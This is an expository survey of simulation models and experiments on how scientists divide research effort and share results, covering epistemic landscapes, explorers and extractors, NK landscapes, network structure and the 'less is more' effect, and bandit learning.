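*Controls* ignore everyone else. A control steps forward one square and compares it with the square she left. If the new square is higher, she steps forward again. If it is lower, she goes back and picks a new direction at random. If the two are equally high, she usually stays put, but has a 2% chance of stepping in a random direction.

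*Followers* check whether anyone has visited the eight squares around them. A follower moves to the highest visited square if it is higher than her own. If none is higher, she moves to an unvisited square, or stops if all eight have been visited. If nobody has visited any of the eight, she picks one at random.

A *maverick* moves to an unvisited neighbouring square as long as her last step did not take her downhill. If every neighbouring square has been visited, she moves to a higher one or stops. After a downhill step, she goes back and turns in a random direction.

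Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of simulations, taking 80 rounds on average. Ten controls did so in 95%, but took about 6,000 rounds. Ten followers never found both. Weisberg and Muldoon also found that 400 mavericks explored 90% of the squares on the two hills, while 400 followers explored 17%.

In Weisberg and Muldoon's best-known result, adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised the share of the hills that the group explored from 7% to 15%, and adding ten to 400 followers raised it from 17% to 28%. They reported these as increases of 214% and 165%, but those figures are the new shares as percentages of the old ones. The increases are about 114% and 65%. Ten mavericks added 11 percentage points in the larger group and 8 in the smaller one, so Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that the mavericks were also helping followers to get unstuck. They thought the best community would have many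 followers and a few mavericks, because unconventional research probably costs more.

### An error in the program

In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) read the code and found that it did not match the published rules. A follower was supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher than her own, but in the program she also moved if it was at the same height.

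This small difference trapped most followers. When a follower alone on the plain steps onto a new square, the only visited square nearby is the one she has just left. It is level with hers, so she goes back, and she keeps stepping between the two squares for the rest of the simulation. Hardly any followers reached a hill unless they had started beside one. Grim (2019), in *Modeling Epistemology*, reports the same error and concludes that the model does not support the claims made for mixed groups.

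Alexander and colleagues corrected the program and counted the followers' and mavericks' discoveries separately. On their own, 100 followers explored 23% of the squares on the hills. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers explored 21%. The combined group still explored more than the followers had alone, but only because of what the mavericks found.

The program also had a problem with the controls, which stood still 98% of the time on the plain. In the corrected simulations, 100 controls typically found both peaks in 41 steps, while 100 mavericks took 54, even though the controls paid no attention to one another.

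Alexander and colleagues also distinguished *epistemic coordination*, in which researchers work on different things, from *cognitive diversity*, in which they use different rules for choosing what to work on. To show that a group can have the first without the second, they simulated a "swarm" whose members all follow one rule and turn away from any colleague who comes too close. The members spread out well, and a swarm of 100 typically found both peaks in 37 steps, although members on a hill also had a small chance at each step of guessing the way to the top.

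### Explorers and extractors

The philosopher Johanna Thoma thought the followers did badly because they repeated other people's work, which is useless in a model where the first visit to a square reveals everything about it. Her draft *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (2013) replaced the old rules with two under which everyone avoids visited squares where possible. *Extractors* go to the unvisited square closest to the best discovery in their area. *Explorers* go to the unvisited square farthest from other people's work, and climb when nobody has been nearby.

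Thoma simulated groups of 40 scientists and measured the total height of the squares they had discovered as a share of the total height of all squares on the map. The results depended on how far they could see and move in one step.

| Reach of one step | Explorers only | Mixed group | Extractors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring squares | 67% | 60% (half explorers) | 30% |
| Up to ten squares away | 58% | 93% (40% explorers) | 85% |

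These figures are for 150 rounds. When scientists could move only to a neighbouring square, explorers did better without extractors until late in the simulation. The explorers left long trails of visited squares, and extractors, who could not step over the trails, were trapped on the plain. Thoma suspected that this happened because the map had only two dimensions. Real approaches differ in more than two ways, which leaves more routes around an obstacle. When scientists could reach squares up to ten away, explorers found the hills and extractors then searched them thoroughly.

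Thoma also let scientists see and reach the whole map. All groups then did much worse than with a reach of ten, and even the best mixture had found only 79% after 300 rounds. The extractors all moved to the best discovery so far, so they crowded onto one hill and neglected the other.

The preprint of *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (Thoma, 2014) states that dividing labour helps only if scientists are fairly flexible and know about work unlike their own. It adds that the benefit grows as they become more flexible and better informed, but its figures suggest that the benefit stops growing at some point.

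Even where mixed groups did best, explorers could do worse individually than extractors. With a reach of ten, they discovered less per move, so a scientist who cared only about her own discoveries would choose to be an extractor. Thoma suggested that the extra prestige scientists get for novel work may persuade some of them to explore.

### A battery with three parts

Weisberg and Muldoon's two smooth hills are easy to climb, because every uphill step leads towards a summit. In many real problems, the parts depend on one another, so improving one can make another worse. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues represented such problems in the 1980s with the *NK landscape*. Each design in it consists of N yes-or-no choices. The value each choice contributes depends on K of the others, and the design's score is the average of these values.

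Suppose a laboratory is designing a battery with an electrode, an electrolyte and a separator. Each part can be of an old or a new type, so N is 3. If K is 0, the parts do not affect one another. If each old part contributes 0.6 and each new one 0.9, and the design's score is their average, the score rises from 0.6 with no new parts to 0.7 with one, 0.8 with two and 0.9 with three. A laboratory that improves one part at a time will therefore reach the best design.

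When K is 1, the electrode's value also depends on the electrolyte, the electrolyte's on the separator, and the separator's on the electrode. A part contributes 0.6 if both it and the part it depends on are old, 0.9 if both are new, and 0.3 if one is old and the other is new.

| New parts in the battery | Contributions of the three parts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One | 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4 |
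| Two | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 |

A laboratory that starts with three old parts keeps a design that scores 0.6, although 0.9 is possible. Changing any one part lowers the score to 0.4, so the laboratory rejects every such change. Changing two parts at once gives only 0.5. The design is a *local peak*, which means it is better than every design one change away but not the best overall.

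Communication can make this worse. Laboratory A's battery has three old parts and scores 0.6, while laboratory B's has two new parts and one old part and scores 0.5. If B hears about A's design and copies it, both are stuck at 0.6. If B hears nothing, it will sooner or later replace its last old part and reach 0.9, and A can then copy the result. B's mistake is to give up a lower-scoring design that was one step from the best one. Every score in this example is accurate, whereas in the example of the ten doctors an unlucky run of patients misled everyone.

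Copying part of a design can also lower the copier's score. When B adds its last new part, say the electrode, its score rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If A copies only the electrode, A's score falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

Alexander and colleagues found that this kind of copying helps much more on some landscapes than on others. Researchers seldom know in advance which kind they are on. The simulations compared scientists working alone with scientists who all adopted any single change that had improved a colleague's score. Where the contributions were random, copying made almost no difference to the final scores. With 24 choices that each depended on eight others, the average was 0.70 with copying and 0.68 without. Copying helped a great deal on a more regular landscape, where a choice was worth more the more its neighbours matched it. With 96 choices that each depended on four others, scientists who copied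 did slightly better in about 280 steps than those working alone did in nearly 1,000.

### When less sharing helps

David Lazer and Allan Friedman's *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), published the same year as Zollman's first model, tested how networks affect search on an NK landscape. Each simulated person starts with a random string of choices, as in *Problem Solving in Networks*, a later version of their program on Modeling Commons. In each round, people copy the best solution among their contacts if it beats their own. Otherwise they try changing one of their own choices.

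On complex problems, well-connected groups improved sooner but ended with worse solutions. A good early solution spread quickly through such a group, so everyone then searched for improvements from the same place. Poorly connected groups kept working from several solutions for longer, and some of these led to better ones. On a simple problem, such as the battery with K at 0, nobody can get stuck, so fast sharing does not make the final solution worse.

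Grim reports a similar pattern from a model in which 50 people look for the best hypothesis along a line, each moving part of the way towards any contact who is doing better. On smooth landscapes, people found the highest point in every network. When the highest point was a narrow spike, they found it in 66% of simulations in a ring where each person heard two neighbours, 50% in a ring where each heard four, and 42% in a wheel. They did worst in the complete network, where everyone heard everyone, because they all headed for the same promising spot and jumped past the spike.

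Researchers often call this the "less is more" effect. It is less dependable than these results suggest, and laboratory tests with human groups have given mixed results. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, returned to Zollman's problem of choosing between two methods, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.49. They simulated groups of 3 to 96 scientists and varied *density*, the share of possible links that exist. Each scientist ran one trial per round, compared with 1,000 in Zollman's model.

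After 2,000 rounds, groups of up to eight did better with fewer links, as Zollman had found, but groups of 12 or more did best at a density of about 35%. After 10,000 rounds, groups of 12 also did best with few links, and the best density for larger groups was closer to 20%. Sparse networks therefore seem to have done worse after 2,000 rounds partly because they had too little time. After 2,000 trials of one method, a scientist's estimate of its success rate will typically be off by about 0.01, which is as large as the difference between the two methods' success rates.

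In groups of 48, about 80% of scientists on average ended up with the better method both at a density of 4% and at about 78%, but the outcomes were distributed differently. In the sparse network, most simulations ended with a large majority right and a minority wrong. In the dense network, everyone was right in about three-quarters of simulations and everyone was wrong in the rest. A planner who could not tolerate complete failure would prefer the sparse network, even though it always leaves some scientists using the worse method.

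Jonard and colleagues also tried a compromise that Christina Fang, Jeho Lee and Melissa Schilling had proposed for companies in 2010. They divided 96 scientists into tightly connected groups and redirected some of the links at random, so that a few connected different groups. Groups of 12, 16 or 24 did best, with about a tenth of the links redirected. Each group settled on a method quickly and might choose the wrong one, but the groups made their mistakes separately, and the few links between them let successful groups correct the others. The first few of these links produced most of the improvement.

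These findings fit the argument about locally independent doctors, because many people in a large group can draw on different evidence while still sharing a good deal with each other. Once they do, cutting more links between them mostly delays agreement.

### Theories that look better than they are

In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, scientists learn the true value of an approach as soon as they try it, and in Lazer and Friedman's, people know their true scores. Louis and Dubova's *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (April 2026) drops that assumption. It models what happens when scientists copy the theories that seem most successful but cannot check how good those theories really are.

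The simulated world has between three and eight variables. In some regions the variables are related in regular ways, and elsewhere there is only noise. Between 20 and 200 scientists carry out 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds and share data. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Scientists whose theories fit the data poorly are more likely to copy parts of other scientists' theories. *Success bias* is how strongly they prefer to copy from the theories that look best.

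Louis and Dubova measured a theory's *perceived* success by how well it fitted data the scientists had already collected, and its *actual* success by how well it predicted an unseen sample from the simulated world. In 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings, perceived success generally exceeded actual success. This happened even without copying, and the gap grew as the world became more complex.

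Stronger success bias made theories look better on average but left their actual average quality almost unchanged (a correlation of −0.05), because it improved the worst quarter of theories (0.36) and damaged the best quarter (−0.57). Scientists abandoned bad theories, but they also converged on similar ones. With strong success bias, the predictions of scientists studying the same phenomena were about a quarter as far apart as with weak success bias. In a further experiment, a search program adjusted the scientists' habits to maximise perceived success. It consistently chose strong success bias and the most complex theories allowed, which made the theories' actual performance worse.

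The size of the gap between perceived and actual success is hard to interpret because Louis and Dubova describe the first as absolute error and the second as percentage error. The finding about the best and worst theories avoids this problem because it uses only actual success. The scientists also judged theories against data that had helped produce them, which is a weak test. A community that tested each theory on new experiments before copying it would probably be fooled less often, but it could still lose its variety by copying too much.

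### One searcher with several roles

A single AI system could assign some of its processes to explore and others to extract. In these models, that would work as well as having scientists with different temperaments. Thoma's 40 scientists were all parts of one computer program, so an AI system that gave 16 processes her explorer rule and 24 her extractor rule would make the same discoveries, given the same map and starting places.

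In a footnote, Weisberg and Muldoon similarly treated a mixed population as equivalent to a uniform one whose members each mix strategies. This equivalence does not quite hold on a landscape, because the order of steps matters. A process that switched between following and exploring at every step would take a different path from one that did either consistently, so using fixed roles would be a safer way to reproduce the result.

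The single system would even have an advantage, because it would not need to offer prestige to attract explorers. But it would have to judge the results of the group rather than those of each process. With a reach of ten squares, Thoma's explorers found less per move than her extractors, so a system that reassigned its least productive processes would turn explorers into extractors. If it converted every explorer at the start, the share discovered after 50 rounds would drop from 42% to 25%.

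Having some of each matters more than the exact mixture, because different mixed groups had similar results at that reach. What each process can see also matters more than the mixture. If every extractor could see the whole map, they might all crowd onto one hill, as Thoma's did. The system could prevent this by showing each process only part of the shared record, or by dividing its processes into groups with few links between them, as Jonard and colleagues did with their scientists.

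Assigning roles would not correct errors in how the system measures success. Alexander and colleagues point out that mavericks could do badly if scientists sometimes misjudge an approach, because mavericks avoid approaches that others have already explored. If the first visitor to a peak reports that it is flat, mavericks will stay away from it for a long time. A human colleague with different instruments might go back and notice the mistake. A copy of the process that made the error might well repeat it if it measured the peak in the same way.

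## Testing the effect in other models and in the laboratory, 2008–2025

Zollman's simulations showed that a cycle can outperform a complete network when scientists choose between two nearly equal methods. Later modellers changed his assumptions to see when this result no longer holds, and psychologists and sociologists gave similar problems to groups of people. The benefit of sharing less appeared in some of these tests, but it depends on conditions that many research fields may not meet.

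### Why the problem has to be hard

Zollman wrote in 2007 that the ranking of his three networks stayed the same whatever settings he chose. Rosenstock and colleagues checked this for the cycle and the complete network. They varied the better method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of trials per round from one to several thousand, and the group size from 4 to 100. They ran at least 10,000 simulations at each setting.

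With 10 scientists and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's accuracy advantage over the complete network fell below 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time and the old one 50%. The advantage vanished when the better method's success rate was 52.5% or higher. Over most of the range tested, the cycle slowed the scientists down without making them more accurate. The complete network was never more accurate than the cycle, so Zollman's ranking may still hold by a margin too small to detect.

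Some arithmetic shows why the advantage disappears. Suppose five of the ten scientists try the better method in the first round. If fewer than half of their trials succeed, the better method looks worse than the old one. The table gives the chance of this for one scientist's trials and for all five scientists' trials combined.

| Success rate of the better method | One scientist, 1,000 trials | Five scientists, 5,000 trials |
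|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | 44% |
| 0.51 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.525 | 5% | 0.02% |

At a success rate of 0.501, pooling barely helps, because 5,000 trials give a misleading result almost as often as 1,000 do. At 0.525, pooling protects the group, because a scientist working alone gets a misleading result about one time in 19, while five who pool their results get one about one time in 5,000.

A larger group pools more trials, so it gains less from the cycle. This is why the cycle raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in the runs with 100 scientists, even at a success rate of 0.501.

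Running fewer trials per round, by contrast, increased the cycle's advantage. Rosenstock and colleagues explain that scientists who update more often see more short, misleading runs of results. The doctor who starts with a credence of 0.8 and reconsiders after every patient has about a 20% chance of ever giving up the better treatment. If she reconsiders only after every hundred patients, the chance is about 1%, because later cures have usually outweighed any bad run by then.

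The cut-off of 52.5% therefore applies to groups of ten in which each member runs 1,000 trials before reconsidering. Doctors who reconsider after ten or twenty patients face a harder problem at the same success rates.

Rosenstock and colleagues found it odd to recommend that scientists share less data in fields where good data are scarce. They preferred that some scientists keep investigating both theories even when one looks worse, or that the field demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. The doctor who waits for a hundred patients applies such a standard while still sharing all her data with her colleagues.

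If the treatment really cures only 40% of patients, however, waiting leads to fewer cures. A doctor who reconsiders after every patient drops it after about 20 patients on average. The doctor who waits gives it to at least 100 and cures about eight fewer patients.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that people should worry somewhat less about well-connected sciences, since nobody knows which model settings match a real field. For the same reason, nobody can rule the problem out in a small field that studies small differences.

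### Cautious scientists and critical ones

In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) kept the problem hard and changed how the scientists behave. Their groups had 4 to 11 members. The two theories started with success rates of 0.5 and 0.499, as in Zollman's 2010 model, but the rates drifted apart because people who work on a good theory get better at applying it. Every 100 rounds, the better theory's rate rose by a thousandth of its remaining distance to 1, first from 0.5 to 0.5005, and the other theory's rate fell towards 0 in the same way.

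A community that abandons the better theory in this model eventually comes back to it. Frey and Šešelja therefore measured how long the scientists took to agree on the better theory, instead of how often they did so. They tested three further changes:

- *Criticism:* a scientist who hears unexpectedly good results from the rival theory re-examines her own, which speeds up the improvement of a good theory and the decline of a bad one.
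- *Inertia:* a scientist switches only after the rival has looked better for ten rounds.
- *A margin:* a scientist treats the theories as equally good unless the rival's estimated success rate is at least 0.1 higher.

The cycle did better than the complete network only when the scientists had neither inertia nor a margin. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, points out that criticism alone did not remove the cycle's advantage. These results fit Zollman's finding that stubborn scientists do better in a complete network, and they suggest that a little caution may be enough to remove that advantage.

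Frey and Šešelja also used the model to ask whether too much sharing delayed the discovery of what causes ulcers. In *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, they assumed that doctors pursued both hypotheses until the 1950s and only the acid hypothesis until the 1980s, then agreed on bacteria in the 1990s. On this timeline, the wrong consensus lasted less than a third of the whole period. About 7% of the simulations with a cycle network fitted this pattern, compared with 0.6% of those with a complete network, where scientists usually spent a larger share of the time agreeing on the wrong theory. Frey and Šešelja concluded that wide sharing probably did not cause the delay, and that a lack of criticism or caution was a more likely cause.

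This conclusion depends heavily on the dates. Radomski and colleagues found hardly any work on bacteria as a cause of ulcers even in the decade before Palmer's survey. If the wrong consensus had already formed by then, it lasted longer than Frey and Šešelja assumed, and the case against the complete network is weaker.

### Scientists who exchange arguments

AnneMarie Borg, Frey, Šešelja and Christian Straßer built a model in which scientists exchange arguments instead of counts of successes. Each theory is a collection of arguments, which stand for published studies. An argument can attack part of a rival theory or defend its own theory against an attack. The scientists explore these arguments gradually and succeed if they agree on the one theory that can be defended against every attack.

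Better-connected groups succeeded more often under a variety of conditions. Šešelja gives two reasons. First, a scientist in this model learns about the rival theory while working on her own theory, because attacks on her theory show what the rival can explain. Second, a scientist needs a fairly complete picture to judge a theory. If she has read three favourable studies but missed the paper reporting that nobody could replicate them, she will think the theory is sound. Scientists with few contacts miss more such papers.

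Zollman's result requires that people get evidence only about the option they choose, and the first of these assumptions removes that condition. The second adds a disadvantage of isolation that his model leaves out, since his scientists may have too little evidence but never see only one side of an argument. Zollman notes that the value of communication in these models also depends on whether scientists are willing to share arguments against their own position.

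### Better ways to keep rival hypotheses alive

A field that needs more diversity can get it without restricting communication. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2022) compares seven sources of diversity that modellers had studied: sparse communication networks, stubbornness, confirmation bias, distrust between groups, commercial secrecy, prejudice against some researchers' testimony, and funding for risky or exploratory work.

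Several of these help a community at some members' expense, or help only part of it. In a model by Wu, company scientists read everyone's published results but share none of their own. The academics have less evidence, so they spend longer testing options that turn out to be worse. The company scientists learn from all this work and reach the truth more often. The same thing happens when a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalised group, whose members still listen to everyone. Wu and O'Connor think the injustice and the lasting disagreement this can cause far outweigh the benefit.

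They also advise against limiting communication. Limits would be hard to arrange, would delay progress when a problem turned out to be easy, and might leave a field permanently divided. They make an exception for independent checks. Four teams working on the Event Horizon Telescope each produced an image of a black hole without consulting the others, and compared the images only at the end. This made it less likely that one team's mistake would spread to the rest. The benefit is different from that of keeping a rival theory alive, because all four teams were trying to produce the same image.

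Wu and O'Connor recommend three measures. First, funding bodies should spend most of their money on the most promising theories and smaller sums on the others. Where experts disagree about which these are, a funder could hold a lottery that gives the favourites a better chance. Long-term grants could protect laboratories that already work on unpopular approaches and would find it expensive to change. Second, companies should have to publish their results, perhaps after a set period so that they still have a reason to do the research. Third, research communities should recruit people from more varied backgrounds and promote the work of those whom colleagues tend to overlook.

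Under the funding proposal, a real institution would do part of the job of Kitcher's central planner, and it could misjudge a theory's prospects too. The funder's influence would also be limited, since businesses carry out about 75% of research and development in the United States. In medicine, doctors may ethically enrol patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better. Wu and O'Connor suggest that where doctors disagree, a funder could pay each side to test the treatment it prefers. This would not help once hardly any doctors favour one of the treatments, which is when a neglected hypothesis most needs support.

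### Experiments with groups of people

The simulated scientists follow fixed rules, and people may not behave like them. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), participants guessed numbers between 0 and 100 for 15 rounds. A hidden curve, plus some random noise, determined how many points each guess earned. Participants also saw their network neighbours' guesses and scores. Groups whose links formed local clusters did better when the best answer was hard to find, while groups with more long-range links did better when it was easier. Rosenstock and colleagues later found roughly the same pattern in simulations.

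Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got a different result in 2012. They compared eight networks in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the most valuable spot. They found that "efficient networks perform unambiguously better than inefficient networks", though they had expected a rugged map to favour networks that spread information slowly. Zollman seems to be mistaken in listing this experiment among those in which limiting information helped. Wu and O'Connor describe it as evidence for the opposite, as does Šešelja.

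Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) gave groups of six a game about inventing potions. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* describes how each player started with the same six ingredients and combined them into stronger ones. The best potion required the final products of two separate lines of discovery. In some groups, all six players saw everyone's discoveries. In others, according to *Collective minds*, players worked in three pairs and changed partners twice. Only groups that worked in pairs made the best potion. The pairs followed different lines of discovery, and players combined the results after changing partners.

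The potions game rewards diversity by design, because no single line of discovery leads to the best potion. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* revisits this kind of experiment with further simulations and reports that the best network under some conditions can be the worst under others, and that luck often mattered as much as the network.

Martin Jönsson, Ulrike Hahn and Erik Olsson (2015) ran simpler experiments in which people formed an estimate, saw their neighbours' estimates and could then revise their own. In one of them, a "small world" network, with mostly local links and a few long ones, produced smaller errors than a complete network. Rosenstock and colleagues cite this as some evidence for a Zollman-like effect. But nobody gathered new evidence, so the complete network cannot have done worse because people stopped searching too early. The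 result is better evidence that people can influence one another too much.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports the clearest result in favour of sharing less. Brackbill and Centola asked 180 people with training in statistics to build models that predicted, for example, a large company's weekly sales. Each model could include or leave out any of 14 variables, which gave 16,384 possible models. The value of including one variable depended on which others were included, much as with the parts of the battery.

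Brackbill and Centola ran eight pairs of competitions, seven with groups of 10 and one with groups of 20. Both groups in a pair had the same problem and starting models. In one group everyone was connected to everyone else, and in the other each person was connected to four neighbours. People in the fully connected group saw only the top four solutions, so everyone had the same amount to read. In each of 15 rounds, participants could add or remove one variable, or copy someone else's model.

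After the first round, the complete networks were well ahead, because 64% of their members had immediately copied the best model available. By the end, the less connected group had found a better model in all eight pairs. If the network made no difference, this would happen about one time in 256. The less connected groups found the best possible model in four of the eight pairs, and the complete networks never did. People in both kinds of group explored equally often, but those in the less connected groups started from more varied models and so discovered 36% more solutions.

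### Why the experiments disagree

Brackbill and Centola think the conflicting results come from differences in the tasks. Their participants could change only one variable at a time, and if they tried a worse model, the software returned them to their previous one. A group whose members had all copied the same mediocre model could therefore get stuck on it. Mason and Watts's players, as Šešelja notes, could copy a good solution and then search freely for a better one. Copying was less likely to leave them stuck, so they had more to gain from hearing about good solutions quickly.

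How people learn from one another also matters. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, by Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic, reports both results from a single set of simulations. Dense networks did better when people adopted the solution most of their contacts used, and sparse networks did better when people copied their most successful contact, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*. Following the majority spreads a good solution more slowly, because several of a person's contacts must adopt it before that person does, so it can preserve variety even in a dense network.

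Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, distinguish copying a colleague's solution from asking for her advice. In their model, sixteen simulated people search a rugged map, and each has a skill that reveals some places others cannot see. People who copy move to the best neighbour's position, while people who collaborate stay where they are and learn which nearby places their neighbours' skills reveal. A line network did better than a complete one when people only copied, but worse when they only collaborated.

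Groups that mostly copied also found worse top solutions than the same people working alone, although copying raised the average. Akçakır and colleagues suggest that a well-connected group should collaborate first and copy later. Their model shows one way to get both results, but it does not fully explain Mason and Watts's experiment, because those players saw only one another's choices and scores and could not offer advice.

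None of these experiments tested people on Zollman's problem, in which they get evidence only about the method they choose. The experiments in which sparse networks did better mostly support the version of the effect found on rugged landscapes, where people get stuck on a good solution. They offer much less evidence about groups that abandon a good method after a run of bad luck.

### What simplified models can show

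A single model in which more communication harms science refutes the claim that it always helps, however strange the model's assumptions. Philosophers call this a "how-possibly" explanation. Rosenstock and colleagues think that Zollman's models are meant to do more than this, because philosophers cite them when discussing what real scientists should do. They call the models "how-potentially" stories, which describe something that might happen in a real community and so deserves further study. On this reading, it matters how easily the effect disappears, because a fragile effect is less likely to occur in practice.

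Frey and Šešelja are more sceptical. They borrow a joke from the economist Paul Pfleiderer, who imagined a model in which people should drink alcohol all day, because it leaves out liver disease, drunk driving and lost jobs. The conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, but nobody learns anything about alcohol from it. Frey and Šešelja argue that a model of science explains real events only after its makers have varied the numbers, replaced unrealistic assumptions with better ones, and matched it to a particular case. Until then, they argue, it is mainly useful for suggesting ideas.

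Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman replied in 2021 that this standard is too strict for some models. They argued that a modeller may need only plausible assumptions and a simplified historical example to show that something can happen. That is reasonable for a warning, but a policy of restricting communication would need stronger support, because it would certainly slow research and might bring no benefit.

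By 2022 Šešelja saw the variants as a way to find out when the warning applies. She concluded that heavy sharing can cause a community to abandon the better hypothesis when the inquiry is difficult, nothing else keeps members' views varied, and work on one hypothesis reveals nothing about its rival. She added that further studies might identify more conditions.

Zollman reached a similar position in his 2025 survey of the field. He wrote that whether more connections help people form reliable beliefs depends on what they are trying to learn. Once that is specified, he thinks, models and experiments give fairly dependable results. But researchers can rearrange the contacts of five or ten people in a laboratory much more easily than those of a thousand, and they have yet to test many of the models' predictions about whole communities.

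## Whether a patient explorer escapes the effect, 2011–2026

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* models scientists as myopic because Zollman thought that science rewards current success and that researchers leave risky tests to one another. A researcher with other incentives could keep testing the method she thinks is worse, and so keep learning about it.

### Eight agents who sometimes try the other option

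Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, gave their agents a tendency to explore. Eight agents choose repeatedly between a safe action, which always yields 0, and a risky one, which yields 1 on average with a standard deviation of 9. Each agent works out which action has done better so far, using its own results and its neighbours'. It takes that action with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, a rule that computer scientists call *ε-greedy*.

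When ε was low, agents in a cycle earned more than agents in a complete network, much as in Zollman's earlier models. When ε was high, the complete network did better. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with ε at 0.05 and at 0.35 and found the same reversal.

Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose all eight agents wrongly prefer the safe action. In a complete network, every agent sees the result whenever anyone tries the risky action. That happens in about 34% of rounds if ε is 0.05 and 97% if ε is 0.35, so a group that explores often soon has the evidence to correct its mistake. An agent in a cycle sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours, so she sees a result from the risky action in 14% of rounds at the lower ε and 73% at the higher. When agents explore often, the cycle mainly delays the evidence that would correct their mistake.

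The network mattered less when the problem was easier, as it had in Zollman's own model. In the reruns, each agent repeated her chosen action 50 times a round. If the risky action pays 1 on average, 50 payoffs total less than zero about 22% of the time, which makes the better action look worse. If the action pays 4 on average, this happens less than once in a thousand rounds.

However, constant exploration is wasteful. An agent with ε at 0.35 takes the action she thinks is worse in about a third of all rounds, and she keeps doing so long after the evidence has shown which action is better.

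### Leaving the exploring to colleagues

Kummerfeld and Zollman also argued that scientists left to themselves will explore less than the community needs. Wu and O'Connor describe this as a free-rider problem, because exploration is a public good. Kummerfeld and Zollman called science without institutional control the "scientific state of nature" and concluded that encouraging unpopular, risky research would sometimes improve on it.

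In *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*, Manso and Pourbabaee (2026) work out the incentives for two researchers over two periods. Suppose a new method either works half the time or never works. A success is worth 1, a failure −0.5, and the old method 0. The researchers see each other's results after the first period and care equally about both periods. The table uses Manso and Pourbabaee's formulas to give the lowest credence in the new method at which it is worth trying in the first period.

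| Who decides | Lowest credence for trying the new method |
|---|---|
| A myopic researcher | 0.67 |
| A forward-looking researcher whose colleague is already trying it | 0.62 |
| A forward-looking researcher whose colleague is not trying it | 0.57 |
| A planner who counts both researchers' gains | 0.50 |

At a credence of 0.55, the planner would have one researcher try the new method, but neither researcher would choose to try it. Looking ahead therefore helps, but it would help more if each researcher also considered what her colleague could learn.

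A better connection between the two researchers can make them worse off overall. Results spread more reliably, but at some point one researcher stops exploring and waits for the other's results, and their combined gains drop suddenly. Each such drop matters less in larger groups. As the number of researchers grows without limit, the drops vanish and extra connections no longer reduce the average gain. Like the Zollman effect, this harm mainly affects small communities.

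People also free-ride in laboratory experiments. In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) had pairs of players decide whether to try an uncertain option when each could learn from the other's results. The players valued information less than they should have, but they still behaved strategically. When only one player tried the option in the first period, it was the one the theory predicted in at least 96% of cases.

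### Methods that suit a group but not an individual

An explorer can avoid the loss from a constant ε by exploring less as she learns more. In *The Independence Thesis* (2011), Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks asked whether such methods work equally well for a lone researcher and for a group. They counted a method as successful if the chance of choosing the best action approaches 1 as research goes on.

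This standard concerns what researchers do, whatever they believe. A scientist who used each theory in turn forever would learn which was best but would use it no more often than the others. Physicists who worked this way would still run experiments based on Aristotle's physics, and doctors would still prescribe outdated treatments.

A lone researcher can succeed by choosing a theory at random with probability 1/(n + 1) at step n, and otherwise using the theory that has done best so far. She makes only about 13 random choices over a million steps, but the number grows without limit, so she never permanently stops testing any theory.

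Now suppose that she explores less the more colleagues she hears from, because they give her more evidence. With three colleagues, the probability of a random choice at step n might be 1/n³. She can then expect to make about 1.2 random choices in an endless career, including her first. A group of such researchers can settle on the wrong theory even though each would have found the right one alone.

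A group can also succeed where its members might fail alone. Suppose each researcher has a favourite theory, which she tries with probability 1/n at step n, and otherwise uses whichever theory has done best. Alone, she can get stuck, because she never tries a theory that is neither her favourite nor the current leader. In a connected group where every theory is somebody's favourite, everyone eventually finds the best theory. This supports Popper's defence of dogmatic scientists, provided they can eventually learn from others and every theory has a champion. The bacterial explanation of ulcers had hardly any champions between 1954 and 1979.

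Mayo-Wilson and colleagues showed that a group will find the best action if each member uses a method that finds it whatever their neighbours do. A method's success in isolation does not guarantee this, so testing one copy of an AI research system by itself would not establish how a thousand connected copies would behave.

### What bandit theory proves

Computer scientists usually judge a rule for bandit problems by its *regret*, the expected number of successes it loses compared with always using the best option. Suppose a myopic doctor has a 10% chance of getting stuck with a treatment that cures one fewer patient in every hundred than its rival. On average she loses one cure per thousand patients, or 1,000 in the first million and 10,000 in the first ten million. Her regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of patients.

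In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) modelled people who arrive one at a time, see every earlier result, and choose once between two options, like customers who read reviews before buying. They proved that if everyone is greedy and picks the option with the better record, there is a substantial chance that all but a few pick the worse one. This remains true when they start with many trials of each option. Pessimism about uncertain options does not help, and neither does a moderate, fixed amount of optimism, though more optimism makes failure less likely. A small share of very optimistic people can greatly reduce everyone's losses, because the rest learn from their results.

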